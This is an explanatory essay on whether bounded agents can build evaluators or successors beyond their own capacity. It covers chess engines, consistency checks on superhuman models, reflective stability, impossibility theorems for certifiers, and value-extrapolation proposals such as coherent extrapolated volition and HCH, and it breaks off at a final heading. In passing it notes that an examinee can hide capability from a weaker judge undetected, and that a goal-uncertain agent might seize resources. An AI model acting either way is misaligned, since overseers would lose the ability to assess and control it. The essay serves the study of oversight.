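# Bounded evaluators and reflective stability: can an agent set standards beyond its own capacity?

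## What the question asks

An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and goals, such as a person, an institution, or a game-playing program. Every known agent is bounded, meaning it has limited time and memory, knows only some of what bears on its choices, and cannot always tell different things apart. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, attribute part of this to size. An agent that lives inside the world it acts on is smaller than that world, so it cannot carry an accurate and detailed model of the whole, and it may not be able to reason as well as its goals require.

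Bounded agents have to judge things, and they often want to judge better than they can. The question is whether a bounded agent can construct criteria and evaluators that go beyond its own capacity, and what it could then know about them. A criterion is a rule for which outcomes, answers or agents count as better, whether or not anyone can apply it. An evaluator is whatever applies a criterion and returns a verdict, such as a referee, an examination board or a program that grades other programs. The question comes up in philosophy, in computability theory, and in agent foundations, a mostly mathematical field that studies how a reasoning agent could work.

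"Constructing criteria beyond one's capacity" is ambiguous, though. It can mean stating a criterion one cannot apply, building an evaluator that applies it better than one could, having good reason to trust that evaluator, or coming to hold values one does not yet hold. An argument that settles one of these may not settle the others. A beginner at chess can illustrate all four.

### The beginner and the engine

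The beginner can state the criterion "White can force a win from here" on the day she learns the rules. It means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White again has a suitable move, and so on until checkmate. The criterion is precise. Because chess involves no chance, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) point out in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, every position has a definite value under best play by both sides: White wins, Black wins, or they draw.

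For most positions, Anderson and colleagues write, the computation needed to apply the criterion is far beyond both human players and chess programs. The exceptions are positions with few pieces left, which programmers have solved by working backwards from finished games and recording the value of each earlier position in lists called tablebases. A chess game starts with thirty-two pieces. In 2016, a tablebase for every position with up to six pieces was manageable, but one for seven pieces took more than a hundred terabytes.

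The beginner lacks only the time and storage to apply her criterion. With enough of both, the backward method would work on a full board, and it is a computable procedure, meaning a recipe that a machine could follow step by step without further judgement. Other criteria can't be decided even with unlimited time and storage. For example, no computable procedure that always halts can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running, although the criterion takes one line to state. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators that must always halt with a verdict, even though the true score behind the verdict need not be computable.

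Suppose the beginner writes a chess engine, a program that looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. She can do this without playing well. The engine may soon beat her every time, and it may apply her criterion much better than she does, though still imperfectly. Moser and colleagues define two properties that distinguish the ways it can fall short. An evaluator is sound if everything it accepts meets the criterion, and complete if it accepts everything that meets the criterion. So an engine is sound if White can force a win in every position it labels "White wins", and complete if it gives that label to every position in which White can force a win. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an engine that never uses the label is sound and one that applies it to every position is complete.

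A tablebase has both properties for the small set of positions it covers. An ordinary engine can analyze any position but, as Anderson and colleagues stress, mostly without any absolute guarantee about its moves. Logicians use the word "soundness" in much the same way. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements, so a machine can check any proof line by line. The system is sound if everything it proves is true.

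Having written the engine does not by itself give the beginner reason to trust it, since she may have reversed the sign of a score somewhere. Seeing it win whole games is only weak evidence that the single verdict in front of her is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes another test. If she swaps White's and Black's set-ups, along with whose turn it is, the problem is the same, and the engine should give the player to move the same chances as before. She can check this without knowing who stands better.

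Fluri and colleagues ran checks of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an engine well above human strength, which scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They swapped the colours, and they rotated or reflected boards without pawns, neither of which should affect the score. Swapping the colours changed it by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board changed it by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The estimated chance of winning changed by as much as 69%. Searching for failures with a genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

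A failed check proves that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, though not which one, while a passed check proves little, since a program that answered "draw" to every position would pass them all. In the vocabulary above, the beginner's checks are a sound but incomplete evaluator of the engine's errors, and Fluri and colleagues chose them knowing this tradeoff. The results also suggest that the beginner might have good reason to rely on Leela in positions that arise in ordinary games, but much less reason in positions that someone has picked to fool it.

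Finally, she may not care about the engine's verdict. Perhaps she plays for spectacular sacrifices and finds a forced win in sixty quiet moves dull. Then even if the verdict is correct and she has every reason to believe it, it gives her no reason to prefer one move to another. She would have to want something new, and it isn't obvious that a stronger engine would change what she wants.

Agents may also resist such changes. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, describes Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then kill people, which is terrible by his present values. The beginner's case is milder. She might welcome a taste for quiet endgames, or decide years later that she had wanted it all along. Whether an agent's existing values would block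 such a change or guide it is disputed.

The four meanings do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. For example, a club player may have excellent reason to trust a grandmaster's judgment that a position is "harmonious" without being able to say what harmony is.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Trusting something more capable than oneself seems paradoxical at first, and the standard example is again from chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, could not have known in advance exactly where it would move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, argues that anyone who knew Deep Blue's moves in advance could play at least as well by making them, and the programmers could not play that well.

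Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* explains why the programmers nevertheless had grounds for running the program. (Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, where much of the agent foundations literature began.) The programmers understood how the program searched the tree of possible moves, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose particular choices the reasoner can't predict because the agent is more capable. As a chess program gets stronger, its makers become more confident that it will win but less able to predict its next move.

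One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could technically predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through all its computations on paper. That seems right, though the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle therefore holds for bounded agents, who must finish their predictions before the game is over.

Justified belief in Deep Blue also did not guarantee that it would play well. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, recalled in a programme carried by UALR Public Radio (2014) that at the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing and was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, when at the last second it switched to a completely different one. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, in a piece on the match, attributes the switch to a bug. He also relays the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took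 the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it shook his confidence.

If Silver is right, one of the best players in history could not tell a malfunction from a deep idea, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a stronger player by its moves alone. The designers could tell the difference because they could find out how the program had produced the move. Their general expectation still held despite the bug, since Deep Blue lost that game but won the match.

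This kind of reasoning also applies to people. In Yudkowsky's example, a player who decides to think for another minute cannot know what she will think, but she would not bother if she expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a traveller plans the driving route through a new city but not the footsteps, and relies on a later self for the rest. A "successor" is either an agent that another agent builds or one that an agent becomes by changing itself. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time, though formalizing an agent's trust in its successor has proved hard.

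### Which successors an agent would build

An agent that can choose its successor is reflectively consistent in some respect if it approves of a successor like itself in that respect. Here, "approves" means only that the agent's own way of choosing permits building such a successor. The agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors like itself in that respect.

An example in Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* shows the difference between reflective consistency and reflective stability. It concerns expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and added up. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility clears a fixed threshold. If a chess-playing satisficer accepts any action that gives it at least a 60% chance of winning, it may also accept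 replacing itself before the match. It expects another satisficer with the same threshold to reach 60%, so it can approve of one and is reflectively consistent. But it might expect a maximiser to win 80% of the time, which also clears the threshold. Nothing in its rule stops it from building the maximiser, which would not satisfice, so it is not reflectively stable.

Some agents fail even the weaker test. On the usual analysis, an agent that follows causal decision theory, which weighs acts only by what they would cause, will replace itself with a different kind of agent if it can.

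The paperclip maximiser, at the other end, is an imagined agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Under ordinary circumstances it builds only successors with the same goal, because any others would make fewer paperclips. The words "in some respect" matter here because the same agent would readily swap its search methods for better ones, so it can be stable in its goal and quite unstable in how it thinks. Yudkowsky warns against treating "stable" as praise. Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser would both refuse to have their values changed, but their self-endorsement doesn't show which of them has the better values.

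### The main answers

Researchers disagree about the answer. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that a judge's limits cap what it can certify, because its verdicts cannot differ where it perceives no difference. Others hold that an agent can be guided by a standard it has only named, just as a person in Yudkowsky's example can be said to want the box with the diamond in it while reaching for the wrong box. A more procedural view is that a weak judge can enforce a standard stronger than itself by checking work it could not have produced. A stricter position, which draws on the formal research announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that an agent should build a stronger successor only after proving the successor trustworthy. Some think proof is too much to ask and accept calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches how often the trusted judge is right. Others would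 change the standards, and ask of a bounded agent only what an agent with its resources could do.

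## The view that a judge's own limits cap what it can certify

The simplest argument for a ceiling starts from what a judge can perceive, and Mahran turns it into a theory. Two inputs belong to the same class if the judge cannot tell them apart. These classes form a partition, meaning that every input the judge might meet belongs to exactly one class, and a more discerning judge has a finer partition. The judge's verdict, like anything else it works out from its perceptions, must be the same for every input in a class, because the judge perceives them all the same way.

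One of Mahran's examples is a judge that marks worked solutions. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The judge's rubric covers only the final answer, so its partition has ten classes, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. The judge can certify that the answer is 7, but not that the reasoning behind it is valid. A longer rubric would not help if it still covered only the answer.

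### A floor without a ceiling

Mahran defines an "echo test" for finding out how much an examinee can tell apart. The judge sends the examinee an input and accepts any reply that the judge cannot tell apart from that input.

Suppose the judge that reads only final answers gives this test to an examinee that also reads the reasoning. When the examinee receives a solution with the answer 7, it can return the valid solution with the answer 7. If it does the same for every other answer, it passes on all twenty inputs. But an examinee that reads only final answers can send the same twenty replies, so the judge cannot tell the two examinees apart.

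An examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 must reply to both in the same way, and since the judge can tell 3 from 8, the examinee fails on at least one of them. Guessing helps only a little. If the examinee answers 3 with probability *a*, it answers 8 with probability at most 1 − *a*, so it passes on both with probability at most *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than 1/4. If the judge tries each input *m* times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1/4 to the power *m*.

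A pass therefore shows that the examinee can tell apart at least whatever the judge can, since an agent cannot act on a distinction it does not see. It sets no upper limit on what the examinee can tell apart, because an agent can always ignore a distinction it sees. Mahran also proves that no other test this judge could grade would reveal more about what the examinee can tell apart, so only a sharper judge, not harder questions, could establish more than this minimum. For the same reason, an examinee can pretend to be no sharper than its judge without its answers revealing the pretense.

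Mahran acknowledges that the idea has a precedent in statistics. In 1953 David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as informative as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added.

The same limit applies when a judge assesses itself. If two inputs look identical to a judge when it meets them separately, it cannot tell from its own perceptions that they differ. Seeing them side by side may help, but Mahran's theory treats the pair as a third input. Certifying that a judge is sharp enough for its job would require a sharper judge, whose own adequacy is equally uncertified.

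These results are highly idealised. Mahran's partitions are exact, whereas real discernment is noisy and comes in degrees. The judge also has no memory between trials. Most importantly, a pass guarantees the floor only if the judge has tried every input. Mahran concedes that this is infeasible and doesn't estimate how many trials are needed to find a pair that the examinee confuses. A pass on a real test therefore usually shows less than a pass in the theorem.

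### A panel can be sharper than its members

Two judges look at a number from 1 to 6. One sees only whether it is odd or even, so she can narrow it to {1, 3, 5} or {2, 4, 6}. The other sees only whether it is low or high, so he can narrow it to {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Neither can ever identify the number alone. If they pool what they see, they can narrow it to {1, 3} (odd and low), {2} (even and low), {5} (odd and high) or {4, 6} (even and high).

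Together the judges can therefore certify that a number is 2, or that it is 5. Each judge alone can tell apart nine of the fifteen pairs of different numbers from 1 to 6. The panel can tell apart thirteen, failing only to distinguish 1 from 3 and 4 from 6.

Mahran calls the combined partition the join, and proves that a new member sharpens a panel exactly when that member separates some pair the panel still confuses, however sharp the member is overall. A third judge who sees only whether the number is divisible by 3 separates eight pairs, fewer than either of the first two. But she can tell 1 from 3 and 4 from 6, so with her the panel can identify every number. A judge who sees only whether the number is 2 would add nothing.

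This concedes quite a lot to opponents of the ceiling, because the cap applies to a particular judge, and someone subject to a low cap may be able to assemble a judge with a higher one. For example, a person who cannot see a number but hears "even" from one judge and "low" from another can conclude that it is 2, which neither judge could have certified. Mahran also leaves open where an agent ends and its tools begin. A shopkeeper who cannot feel the difference between two bags of flour counts as a different judge when using a pair of scales.

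The panel still has a partition of its own, though, and cannot certify anything finer. Enlarging the panel may not help much. Asking one judge repeatedly adds no new distinctions, although averaging the answers may reduce noise, which the theory leaves out. Mahran cites a finding by Yang and colleagues (2026) that juries made from repeated samples of a single language model added little when the samples' errors were correlated. An agent that chooses judges who resemble it should expect the panel to have much the same blind spots as it does.

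### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Mahran's judges are limited by what they perceive, but a judge can also fail even when it has all the relevant information. Moser and colleagues consider a certifier, a program that reads the full code of an existing program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and always halts with a verdict. The certifier should accept *q* if *q* scores higher than *p*, and reject *q* otherwise. They use a very simple score, which is 1 if a program given the input 0 eventually halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

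Their Theorem 1 is that no certifier is both sound and complete for this score. The proof shows how to defeat any certifier *V* that someone might offer. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. Then write a program *q* that, when given the input 0, runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*) and does the following:

- if *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0;
- if *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1.

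Since *V* always halts, so does *q*. If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0, which is no improvement on *p*, so *V* has wrongly accepted it and is not sound. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, which is an improvement, so *V* has wrongly rejected it and is not complete.

The delicate step is having *q* run *V* on its own code, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. For any computable way of rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly like its own rewritten version. Here, the rewriting takes any program *e* and returns the program "run *V* on (*p*, *e*) and do the opposite of what the verdict calls for", and *q* is the program that behaves like its own rewritten version.

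Because *q* always halts, anyone can run it and see its score, and a second certifier could treat *q* as a special case and judge it correctly. But that certifier would misjudge some other candidate. The theorem therefore shows that every certifier misjudges some candidate, but not that they all misjudge the same one.

Moser and colleagues remark that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953). Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. For a fixed *p*, "scores higher than *p*" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues say that their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the certifier, but this seems to be mostly a difference in emphasis, since a well-known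 proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem to build the same sort of candidate.

They also claim to rule out search, in which an agent need not judge every candidate correctly but must find one improvement whenever its source of proposals contains any. Theorem 2 concerns a search program that receives *p* and the code of a program that generates proposals. No such search program can meet three requirements for every generator: it always halts, it returns only proposals that improve on *p*, and it returns an improvement whenever the generator offers one.

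The proof uses a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the search program selects it and 1 if it doesn't. Every later proposal is *p* itself. If the search program selects the first proposal, it has selected a failure. If it doesn't, it has missed an improvement and returned either *p*, which is no improvement on itself, or nothing.

Searching is no easier than certifying in this setting. Suppose the generator repeatedly proposes the same candidate *q*. The search program must then return *q* if it is an improvement and nothing if it is not, which is what a certifier does. Theorem 2 therefore follows from Theorem 1 in a couple of lines, and it adds less to the case for a ceiling than it appears to.

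### Coin flips, secrecy and time limits

Moser and colleagues also consider a certifier that flips coins and must give the right verdict on every pair with probability at least 2/3. Theorem 1 rules this out too if the certifier halts however the coins fall. Such a certifier can reach only finitely many sequences of flips before halting, so an ordinary program can work through all of them, add up the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete certifier with no randomness, which would contradict the theorem.

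Hiding the certifier's code does not make the general guarantee true either. Someone who cannot see the code may be unable to write the candidate that defeats the certifier, but that candidate still exists. Secrecy is therefore a defence only against particular opponents.

Moser and colleagues exempt certifiers that consult a human, since these are not computable procedures in their sense. This assumes that the human is not just a very complicated program, which some philosophers would dispute. Either way, Mahran's bound applies to human judges as well as machines.

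A time limit does restore the guarantees. In Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues replace the true score with a bounded one, under which a program scores 1 only if it halts and outputs 1 within *T* steps. They also fix how many proposals the search program examines and how long each may take to generate. The search program runs *p* for *T* steps, does the same with each proposal in turn, and returns the first that scores higher. This procedure is sound for the bounded score, and it finds an improvement whenever there is one among the proposals it examines.

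The contrarian candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the search program inside itself. The search program takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can also vary with the programs under examination, provided the search program can calculate them first.

The bounded score is computable, but it is only a proxy for the real criterion. If *p* outputs 1 after a million steps, *q* outputs 1 at once, and the limit is a thousand steps, the search program will report *q* as an improvement although the true scores are equal. When the score counts successes over several tasks, a chain of accepted updates can lower the true score while raising the bounded one.

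### A test can only apply its own theory

Even a judge with ample perception and time needs to know what to look for. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that this requirement limits benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. Whoever builds a benchmark must decide which performances count as evidence of an ability and which conditions would reveal its absence, and those decisions amount to a theory of the ability. The finished benchmark cannot distinguish a system that has the ability from one that merely meets the benchmark's criteria, because that would take a second theory to compare with the first.

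Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it, assumes that the real target stays fixed. Kalaitzidis thinks the target can move too. Researchers who build systems to do well on a benchmark may gradually come to understand the ability it is meant to test as whatever the benchmark measures, and then they can no longer see the gap between the two.

His worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn without people managing their training. They suggest comparing the number of trials a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and counting the hours of exposure the machine needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure how quickly a system reaches a result, not how it learns. A machine that adjusts to feedback from its surroundings and one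 that exploits statistical regularities from earlier training might get the same scores, which in Mahran's terms would put them in one class.

Kalaitzidis proposes that testers start from the claimed ability, work out what mechanism it requires, and design a test that only a system with that mechanism should pass. To test whether a system learns from feedback, for example, they could remove the feedback and see whether the learning changes. He has not shown that tests built this way do better, and he says researchers should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. Anyone who cares only about what a system does, not how, may also find his criticism of the original tests less important. Still, his argument supports a modest ceiling on what a benchmark can certify, since it cannot confirm the theory behind it, though someone who compares its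 results with other evidence can find that the theory is inadequate.

### Whether a ceiling means "no"

One reading of these results is that a bounded agent cannot both build an evaluator better than itself and have good reason to rely on it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a similar conclusion about machines with general intelligence in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that an overseer weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots, while an overseer as strong as the system falls under the same theorems and so needs an overseer of its own, and so on without end.

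The second half of this argument is too strong. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not rule out verifying a particular program, even one in a powerful language. People do prove particular programs correct. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can in principle check any single finite system, and that undecidability does not show any actual system to be unsafe. An agent that wants a better evaluator can choose which one to build, and it has good reason to choose one it can check.

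Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, base their reply to Rice's theorem mainly on this. A designer can build an unlimited number of systems that are certain to have a desired property from a few components and operations already proved to have it. If a system always halts, the designer can also check each output before releasing it and substitute a harmless default whenever the check fails. They admit that this moves the difficulty to defining the check.

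Gumbau Mezquita answers that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems, and that checking even one may take far too long. The lack of a general algorithm matters little to someone building a single evaluator, unless the evaluator will later rewrite itself in ways its builder cannot foresee. The time a check takes matters more, because an infeasible check is hardly more useful to a bounded agent than an impossible one. Trying every input of 300 bits, which is fewer than forty characters of text, would take more trials than there are atoms in the observable universe. The practical limit therefore depends more on how much computation a check requires than on undecidability, and that amount varies enormously from one evaluator to another.

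The impossibility theorems also concern a higher standard than most agents need. Moser and colleagues stress that only soundness and completeness together are out of reach. A certifier that accepts a candidate only when it comes with a checked proof of improvement is sound, though it will miss infinitely many real improvements. The chess beginner from the previous section could write a program that labels a position "White wins" only when it has found a forced checkmate within five moves by working through every reply. The program would leave most positions unlabeled, but if she has written it correctly, it is sound and will find wins she would never have seen.

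Discernment also differs from competence, which limits what Mahran's results can show in either direction. An examinee that confuses two questions with different answers must get one of them wrong, so a lack of discernment rules out some competence. But discernment does not guarantee competence, since a program that returns an exact copy of its input passes every judge's echo test without understanding any of it. A judge's coarseness matters only when the criterion depends on a distinction that the judge cannot draw. The judge that ignores the reasoning is adequate for someone who cares only whether the final answer is 7.

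The papers by Mahran and by Moser and colleagues are recent preprints, and other researchers have had little time to respond to them. The central proofs are short enough to check by hand, and Moser and colleagues have published a machine-checked version of their three theorems. It is still unclear how much the theorems imply about judges that people actually build.

The view is hardest to dismiss when it concerns trust in a better judge. Suppose a grandmaster calls one chess position good and another bad, and a beginner sees no relevant difference between them. She learns that the grandmaster is drawing a distinction she cannot draw, but not that he is drawing it correctly, because any test she could grade would treat the two positions alike. Mahran concludes that the supervised party cannot verify a supervisor's adequacy.

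However, this holds only while she looks at the two positions without seeing them played out. If strong players play both out many times, and White keeps winning from one and losing from the other, she can see the difference. In Mahran's theory, a position together with its outcome is a new input, and a judge that confuses two positions may still easily tell a win from a loss.

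## The view that a standard can be named without being applied

The arguments for a ceiling concern what a judge can certify. But describing a criterion can take far less capacity than applying it, and some philosophers and AI researchers think a good description is enough for an agent to aim at the criterion.

A student could write a ten-line program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture. It either halts or runs forever, whether or not anyone finds out. Watching it may never reveal which, because a program that will run forever looks just like one that will halt later.

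Someone may eventually settle this case with a proof, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether every program halts. A contrarian program like the one on which Moser and colleagues' certifiers fail is enough to prove this. A person can still refer to the set of all halting programs and hold true or false beliefs about which programs are in it.

Many other standards are out of reach only for lack of time. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay about giving values to machines, gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). A simple method would find this number, but nobody could finish the count. The prime number theorem still implies that roughly one whole number in 9 × 10^29 is prime near that limit, so someone competing for a prize for the closest estimate could do quite well. Defenders of named standards hope that an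 agent can likewise perform well against a standard it will never fully apply.

### True judges and better-informed selves

David Hume described such a standard in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He asked how one judgment of a poem could be better than another if beauty is a matter of feeling, and answered that the standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with good sense and delicate perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. A reader can accept this standard without being such a critic.

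Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One notices a slight taste of leather, the other a slight taste of iron, and the company laughs at both. When the company empties the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The story shows how people with coarser palates can sometimes confirm a finer judge's verdict. A poem offers no such physical evidence, though, and Hume conceded that people would dispute who the true judges were. He thought this was at least a question of fact, since one can investigate whether a critic is practised or prejudiced.

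Peter Railton developed a similar account of a person's good in two 1986 papers, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism". Roughly, what is good for someone is what a version of them with full and vivid information, and no errors of reasoning, would want them to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

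Lonnie-Plus is choosing for Lonnie rather than for himself, and the two may need different things. A fully informed person has no use for a guidebook but may want his ignorant self to have one. Railton also thought that people could discover what they need by trial and error. Lonnie might try clear fluids, feel better, and come to want them without consulting Lonnie-Plus.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

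In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea to all of humanity. He wanted a goal for an AI much more capable than people, but did not trust any programmer to write down the right moral principles. Instead, the AI would work out what people would want under better conditions.

In Yudkowsky's diamond example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". To find someone's volition, the AI needs a procedure that starts from facts about the person's mind and the world and extrapolates four changes.

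First, Fred would know more, including which box holds the diamond. Second, he would think faster. If he plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, the procedure uses the simpler plan he would find with another week's thought. Third, he would be more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision once his hatred faded, his volition does not include the killing. Fourth, he would have "grown up farther together" with other people, since the values he would form alone in a padded cell are a poor guide to those he would form in company.

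Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable the volition is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the present person. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a remote future self incomprehensible.

The procedure then looks for agreement between people's volitions. It considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky thinks this might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not making everyone eat them.

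He withdrew part of this proposal before the paper was finished. He no longer wanted rules about compromise to be a fixed part of the starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. The starting procedure would mainly determine what procedure people would want, and could then rewrite or abolish itself. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the procedure should fail visibly and safely.

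This makes the proposal more forgiving of mistakes, but it still needs a starting procedure to supply the first question. Yudkowsky says that this procedure must be well defined and good enough to answer very complex questions, yet he describes its workings as "something complicated".

### A utility function nobody could compute

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to fill this gap. Nick Bostrom's phrase "indirect normativity" refers to specifying a way of arriving at values instead of specifying the values themselves. Christiano's construction, as its critics and readers describe it, has three steps:

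- Record data about one person's brain, and let *H* be the model of that brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain the data. Nobody carries out the search, which is only part of the definition.
- Let *T* be an imaginary environment in which the modelled person can deliberate for as long as she likes, with a computer of unlimited power.
- Let *U*, the utility, be whatever number the deliberation finally returns.

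In the discussion of his companion post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says he expects her to start by creating a pleasant place to live and a community to help her, perhaps with copies of herself or models of other people.

Even though the calculation is fixed, its output can depend on the choices of the agent told to maximise it. The modelled person can use her unlimited computer to simulate possible worlds, including the agent and what it does, then return a high number if the agent has acted well and a low one if it has acted badly. She might even require the agent to replace itself with a different kind of agent.

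Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without further restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalized the wrong thing. It argues that researchers should study how human beings decide and then work out how to improve that decision procedure by its own standards. Christiano's definition leaves all this work to the simulated people. That is true, but delegating the work allows someone who cannot do it to name the result. The objection is stronger against anyone who claims that the definition explains what good values are.

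### A beginner who consults copies of herself

*Humans consulting HCH* describes another construction, which does not require anyone to deliberate for centuries. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that gives exactly the answers she would give if she had such a machine herself. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH".

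The chess beginner can use HCH to answer a question far beyond her. To find out whether White, to move, can force a win, she lists White's legal moves and asks a copy of herself about each resulting position. Each copy lists Black's replies and asks further copies about those, and so on. A copy who receives a finished game reports the result. The others only combine the reports they receive. White can force a win from a position if at least one of White's moves leads to a forced win or, when it is Black's turn, if every reply does. If no one makes a mistake, the beginner gets the right answer even though none of the copies plays well.

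From the starting position, she consults 20 copies about White's first moves, and they consult 400 about Black's replies. The next two rounds take 8,902 and 197,281 copies. The full tree would be far too large to run, so HCH defines an answer but doesn't provide a practical way to get it.

*Implementing our considered judgment* states the general idea as a fixed point. Let *J* be a complete list of someone's answers to questions, and let *R*[*J*] be the answers she would give after reflecting with that list at hand. Her considered judgment is a list for which *J* = *R*[*J*], so that consulting it gives her no reason to change it. In chess, the finished games fix all the other answers, by the same backward steps that produce a tablebase. (The rules must prevent games from going on forever.)

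Some questions may have no consistent answer, or more than one. If someone asked "Is your answer to this question no?" consults a copy of herself and truthfully reports whether it answered no, her answer is always the opposite of the copy's. If she and her copies instead pass every difficult question on unchanged, any answer is consistent, but no copy ever supplies one. Giving each copy a smaller budget for consultation than the person who asked it guarantees that the process ends, but the answer then depends on the budget.

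Chess is also unusually easy to divide into smaller questions. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a poem is good or a war is just. If someone doesn't know how to approach a question, a thousand copies of that person may not know either. *Humans consulting HCH* calls its construction the best precise model of enlightened human judgment available, but also "pretty problematic". Practical substitutes, such as a debate between experts before a judge, are meant to provide some of its benefits without building the whole tree.

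### Aiming at a target one cannot compute

An agent doesn't have to run Christiano's deliberation to act on its likely result. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, defenders compare the agent to the goal's designers, who cannot compute *U* either but confidently expect that torturing people would score badly. An agent that can reason as well as the designers should expect the same.

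This works only if the agent can learn something useful about the target. One commentator proposes replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. *U* is then defined as before, after an exhaustive search for the data that produced the code. If only one set of data fits, the definition still picks out the same person and the same *U*. But an agent that studies only the definition can no longer tell that it concerns people, let alone that they dislike torture.

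Two descriptions can name the same standard even if only one of them gives guidance. Christiano suggests elsewhere in the discussion that the agent could learn about the deliberation by watching people or asking them. This would also help with the coded description, if the agent has evidence connecting the code to the person. The agent would then learn about its target from ordinary observation as much as from the formula.

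Its early guesses may also be poor. Some participants worried that an agent uncertain about its goal would begin by seizing resources, which would help with almost any goal, and would do great damage before learning that it should not have seized them. One of them replied that an agent clever enough to take over the world for the sake of *U* could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying things. This is not very reassuring, because seizing resources may be much easier than understanding a person who has reflected for centuries.

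An agent that knew its utility function perfectly would still need to know how to act on it. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection, but points out that an agent also needs to know what it means for an action to lead to one world rather than another. The essay argues that one could delegate this question too. The agent still needs some working rule to start with, as Yudkowsky's procedure does.

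### Could one adviser know every life?

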